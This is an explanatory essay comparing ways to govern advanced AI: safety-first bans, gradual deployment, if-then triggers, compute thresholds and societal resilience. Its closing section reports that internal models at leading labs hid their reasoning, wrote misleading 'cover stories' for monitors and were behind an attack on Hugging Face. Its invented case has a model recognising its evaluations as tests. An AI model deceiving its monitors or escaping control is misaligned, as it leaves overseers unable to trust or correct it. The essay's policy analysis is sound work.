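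Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, keep several options open, and avoid decisions they could not make in small steps. He considered a technology hard to correct if it had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Advanced AI has several of these features. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a small number of models support products in healthcare, finance and education.

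### Requiring developers to show safety first

The strictest response is to treat the most advanced AI like a new drug. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until the public strongly supported it and there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. In a debate moderated by Liron Shapira, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, pointed out that companies selling medicines, cars or aircraft must satisfy independent experts that the benefits outweigh the harms.

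The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, has worked out what such a ban might look like. The case made by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Many experts think there is around a 10 per cent chance that future AI will cause human extinction.
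2. Societies refuse to accept far smaller risks from other technologies, such as nuclear power.
3. The hardest problems of control will appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.
4. Therefore, nobody should build superintelligence until researchers have solved those problems.

The 10 per cent figure is an opinion, and past forecasting tournaments give little reason to trust anyone's estimate for such an event. But the argument would still hold if the figure were much lower. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, compared with the 1,000 that Ord and colleagues supposed society might accept from a particle collider. The third premise is more open to dispute, because researchers can learn to control superintelligence by studying weaker systems if those systems fail in the same ways.

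This approach relies on one general prediction, that people using anything like current methods would probably lose control of AI much smarter than they are, and requires confidence in it, but no forecast of a particular misuse, date or research paper.

Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The upper limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, since these let developers do more with the same computing power.

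Critics object that nobody could ever meet the standard of proof. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, replies that they are not asking for a mathematical proof, which would not guarantee safety anyway. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how much evidence would be enough. The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify what share of scientists makes a consensus, or who counts as a scientist.

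A ban could also prevent people from learning what makes AI safe. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experimenting on a capable model, and might not have found it through theory. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using and studying existing models, which partly answers this objection. But their third premise is that the most serious problems do not occur in those models, so it is unclear how researchers could show that they had solved those problems.

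Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports another criticism, from the former White House staffer Dean Ball, who argues that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". The MIRI proposal partly supports this. Intelligence agencies would search for computer chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore suggests that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws and monitoring needed to stop AI development, and decide later whether to use it.

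### Building gradually and correcting mistakes

AI companies have usually argued that releasing models in small steps is safer than holding them back and releasing something much stronger later. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adapt and lets developers learn from problems while the stakes are fairly low. He added that the company would change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits.

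Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related argument in May 2024. He compared urgent demands to control superhuman AI to a demand in 1925 for safety in aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers could hardly have made such aircraft safe before anyone had invented the jet engine. On this view, safety research done too early is mostly wasted because nobody yet knows which design needs to be made safe.

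Supporters of gradual deployment accept that foresight is poor. They assume instead that each step is small, that somebody will notice mistakes, and that people can correct them before they do too much damage.

Aviation often met those conditions, though people died in the process. The British Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 35 people. The airline stopped flying its Comets, made dozens of changes, and resumed flights in March without having found the cause. Two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank, repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate thousands of flights, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. Their findings made later airliners safer.

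The Comet supports LeCun's point that engineers learn from real machines, but it also supports Tegmark, because officials had certified the aircraft before it carried passengers. Gradual correction worked because each accident was limited to one plane and the airline could ground the rest. Mistakes with AI are not always so limited. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so Collingridge's own advice would count against publishing them. AI may not advance in small steps either, as the jump to Claude Mythos Preview showed.

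If each new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a mistake that nobody can correct, the chance that at least one of 20 models will do so is about 18 per cent. But if a developer can fix each mistake in a week, 20 models might cause many problems without causing a catastrophe.

### Setting triggers in advance

Governments and companies can avoid some arguments about how dangerous AI is by deciding beforehand which findings will make them act. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises a specific response if a model reaches a certain capability. For example, it might promise to strengthen its security and monitor users in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. A sceptic and a pessimist can both agree to this, since the sceptic expects the developer will never have to take these measures.

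Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these rely on if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks. Meta's, for example, commits the company not to release a model it rates as high risk, and to stop developing one it rates as critical. Most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own, while only a few cover harms such as child sexual exploitation. They typically lack the numerical limits on acceptable risk that regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations often set.

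In 2025, companies added safeguards to their models because they could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. They thereby accepted part of the burden of proof, since an inconclusive test led to the same safeguards as a failed one. But they had promised only to add safeguards, so they still sold the models.

If-then commitments require people to foresee the kind of danger, though not when it will arrive, because a danger that isn't listed doesn't trigger any commitment. Anthropic's 2025 policy described cyberattacks only as a risk "under assessment", and when Mythos Preview began breaking into browsers the next year, no rule required the company to withhold the model.

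The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, has a trigger that does not depend on naming a danger. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Legislators chose computing power because nobody can reliably say in advance what a model will be able to do, but a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it:

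operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

For Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, this gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²³ operations, far below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion pieces of text would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell tenfold, a developer could match that larger model with 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute longer when people use it, which doesn't count as training. The act partly allows for this, since the European Commission can change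 the threshold and add smaller models it considers risky.

A rough measure is more acceptable if the consequences of crossing the threshold are mild. If a harmless model exceeds the EU's threshold, its developer has to do some extra testing and paperwork, whereas nobody can train a harmless model that exceeds the MIRI limit.

### Strengthening society's defences

People can also prepare for harmful uses of AI without trying to control which models exist. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. They distinguish three kinds of measure, which correspond to three factors:

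expected harm = P(harmful use) × P(the use succeeds) × damage if it succeeds

Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage. For example, a company can counter fraudulent emails by hiding its employees' contact details, training employees to recognise fake messages, and putting false documents on its servers so that thieves cannot trust what they steal. If these measures halve the likelihood of an attempt, its chance of success, and the resulting damage, respectively, the expected harm falls to an eighth.

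Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will become more important as AI gets cheaper to develop. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required, an amount that was exceptional in 2020. Governments cannot easily supervise a growing number of small developers. The same argument applies to climate change, where cutting emissions and preparing for floods are both worthwhile. By one estimate, 27 per cent of spending on climate change goes to adaptation.

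Adaptation requires less foresight than the alternatives, because a hospital with good backups can recover from many attacks, whichever model the attackers used. But it still requires some foresight, since the process Bernardi and colleagues propose begins with identifying a threat. They call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to adapt, which includes noticing new harms quickly and preparing for known ones.

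Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect models to keep improving quickly and to remain widely available, so they want protections that still work when attempts to control models fail. This position extends the argument that safety is not a property of a model. They also think the slow pace at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet in this respect.

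Slow institutions may be a better reason to doubt dramatic benefits than dramatic harms. A company with a promising drug has to wait for clinical trials, but a criminal can use a working exploit without anyone's approval, and a hospital under attack may need months to replace its old software. If organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, many will also be slow to build the defences they need.

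Some harms also spread faster than any realistic defence. Suppose an outbreak doubles every four days and a vaccine takes 100 days. Without other measures, cases would double 25 times and grow more than 33 million-fold, though a real outbreak would slow as people stayed at home or became immune. MIRI argues that defences will probably not be enough, since AI may make biological weapons easier to produce than to defend against. Good ventilation, stocks of masks and checks on DNA orders would help because they can be in place before anyone knows which pathogen is coming.

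### One model with inconclusive tests

An invented case shows the differences most clearly. A company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In a trial, ten students who used it wrote slightly better plans for growing a dangerous virus than ten students who did not, but the difference may be due to chance. The model also identified several of the company's other tests as tests. The evaluators' best guess is a 2 per cent chance that the model would help somebody start an epidemic.

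| Approach | What happens to the model | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety first | The company keeps it back until it has stronger evidence | People lose a useful model that was probably harmless |
| Gradual deployment | A few thousand vetted users get it, then everyone | The first serious mistake is an epidemic |
| Triggers | The company adds safeguards if its policy counts "cannot rule out" as a trigger | The safeguards fail, or the real danger was not on the list |
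| Stronger defences | The company sells it while governments prepare for outbreaks | The outbreak comes before the defences are ready |

The Statement on Superintelligence would not cover this model because it is not superintelligent. But Scher and colleagues' limit would have prohibited the training run, so nobody would have had to interpret the tests.

A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose two of 100 such models were dangerous. Withholding all 100 would prevent two disasters but lose 98 useful products, which is worthwhile if each disaster would cost more than 49 times what a harmless model is worth. If a harmless model is worth $1 billion, that threshold is $49 billion. A pandemic could easily exceed it, but most cyberattacks would not.

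But the 2 per cent figure is a guess. If the true chance is 10 per cent, keeping the models back is worthwhile when the harm from a disaster is more than nine times the benefit of a harmless model. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the harm must be more than 999 times the benefit. Two people could agree on the benefit of the model and the harm of an epidemic, and still disagree about whether to release it. The burden of proof then determines whose guess the company has to act on.

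Requiring evidence of safety first is easiest to justify for harms like this epidemic, which people could not reverse or defend against in time. For fraudulent emails, where each mistake is small and companies can improve their filters, gradual deployment is usually better. The company could also combine the approaches, for example by withholding the model for six months while DNA suppliers start screening their orders.

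### Law and company practice in 2026

The main laws on general-purpose AI mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose information. They include the EU's AI Act and two others that Bengio and colleagues describe, California's SB 53, which requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, and a South Korean law on AI in critical sectors. None of the three requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, though drug companies need such approval for a new medicine. More than two dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice by December 2025. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to check, before a model is released, its developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

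The companies therefore still decide for themselves how much evidence is enough, and some of their employees no longer trust the results. In November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some employees think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

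The sources were anonymous, and the report does not show what share of employees agree with them. But company leaders have publicly expressed similar worries. Altman, who had argued for gradual release in 2023, praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

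Some people at the companies would prefer to keep the strongest models for internal use. This would stop the public from misusing them, but it would not remove the danger from the models themselves. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule requiring evidence of safety only before release would have applied too late to prevent it. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve its security.
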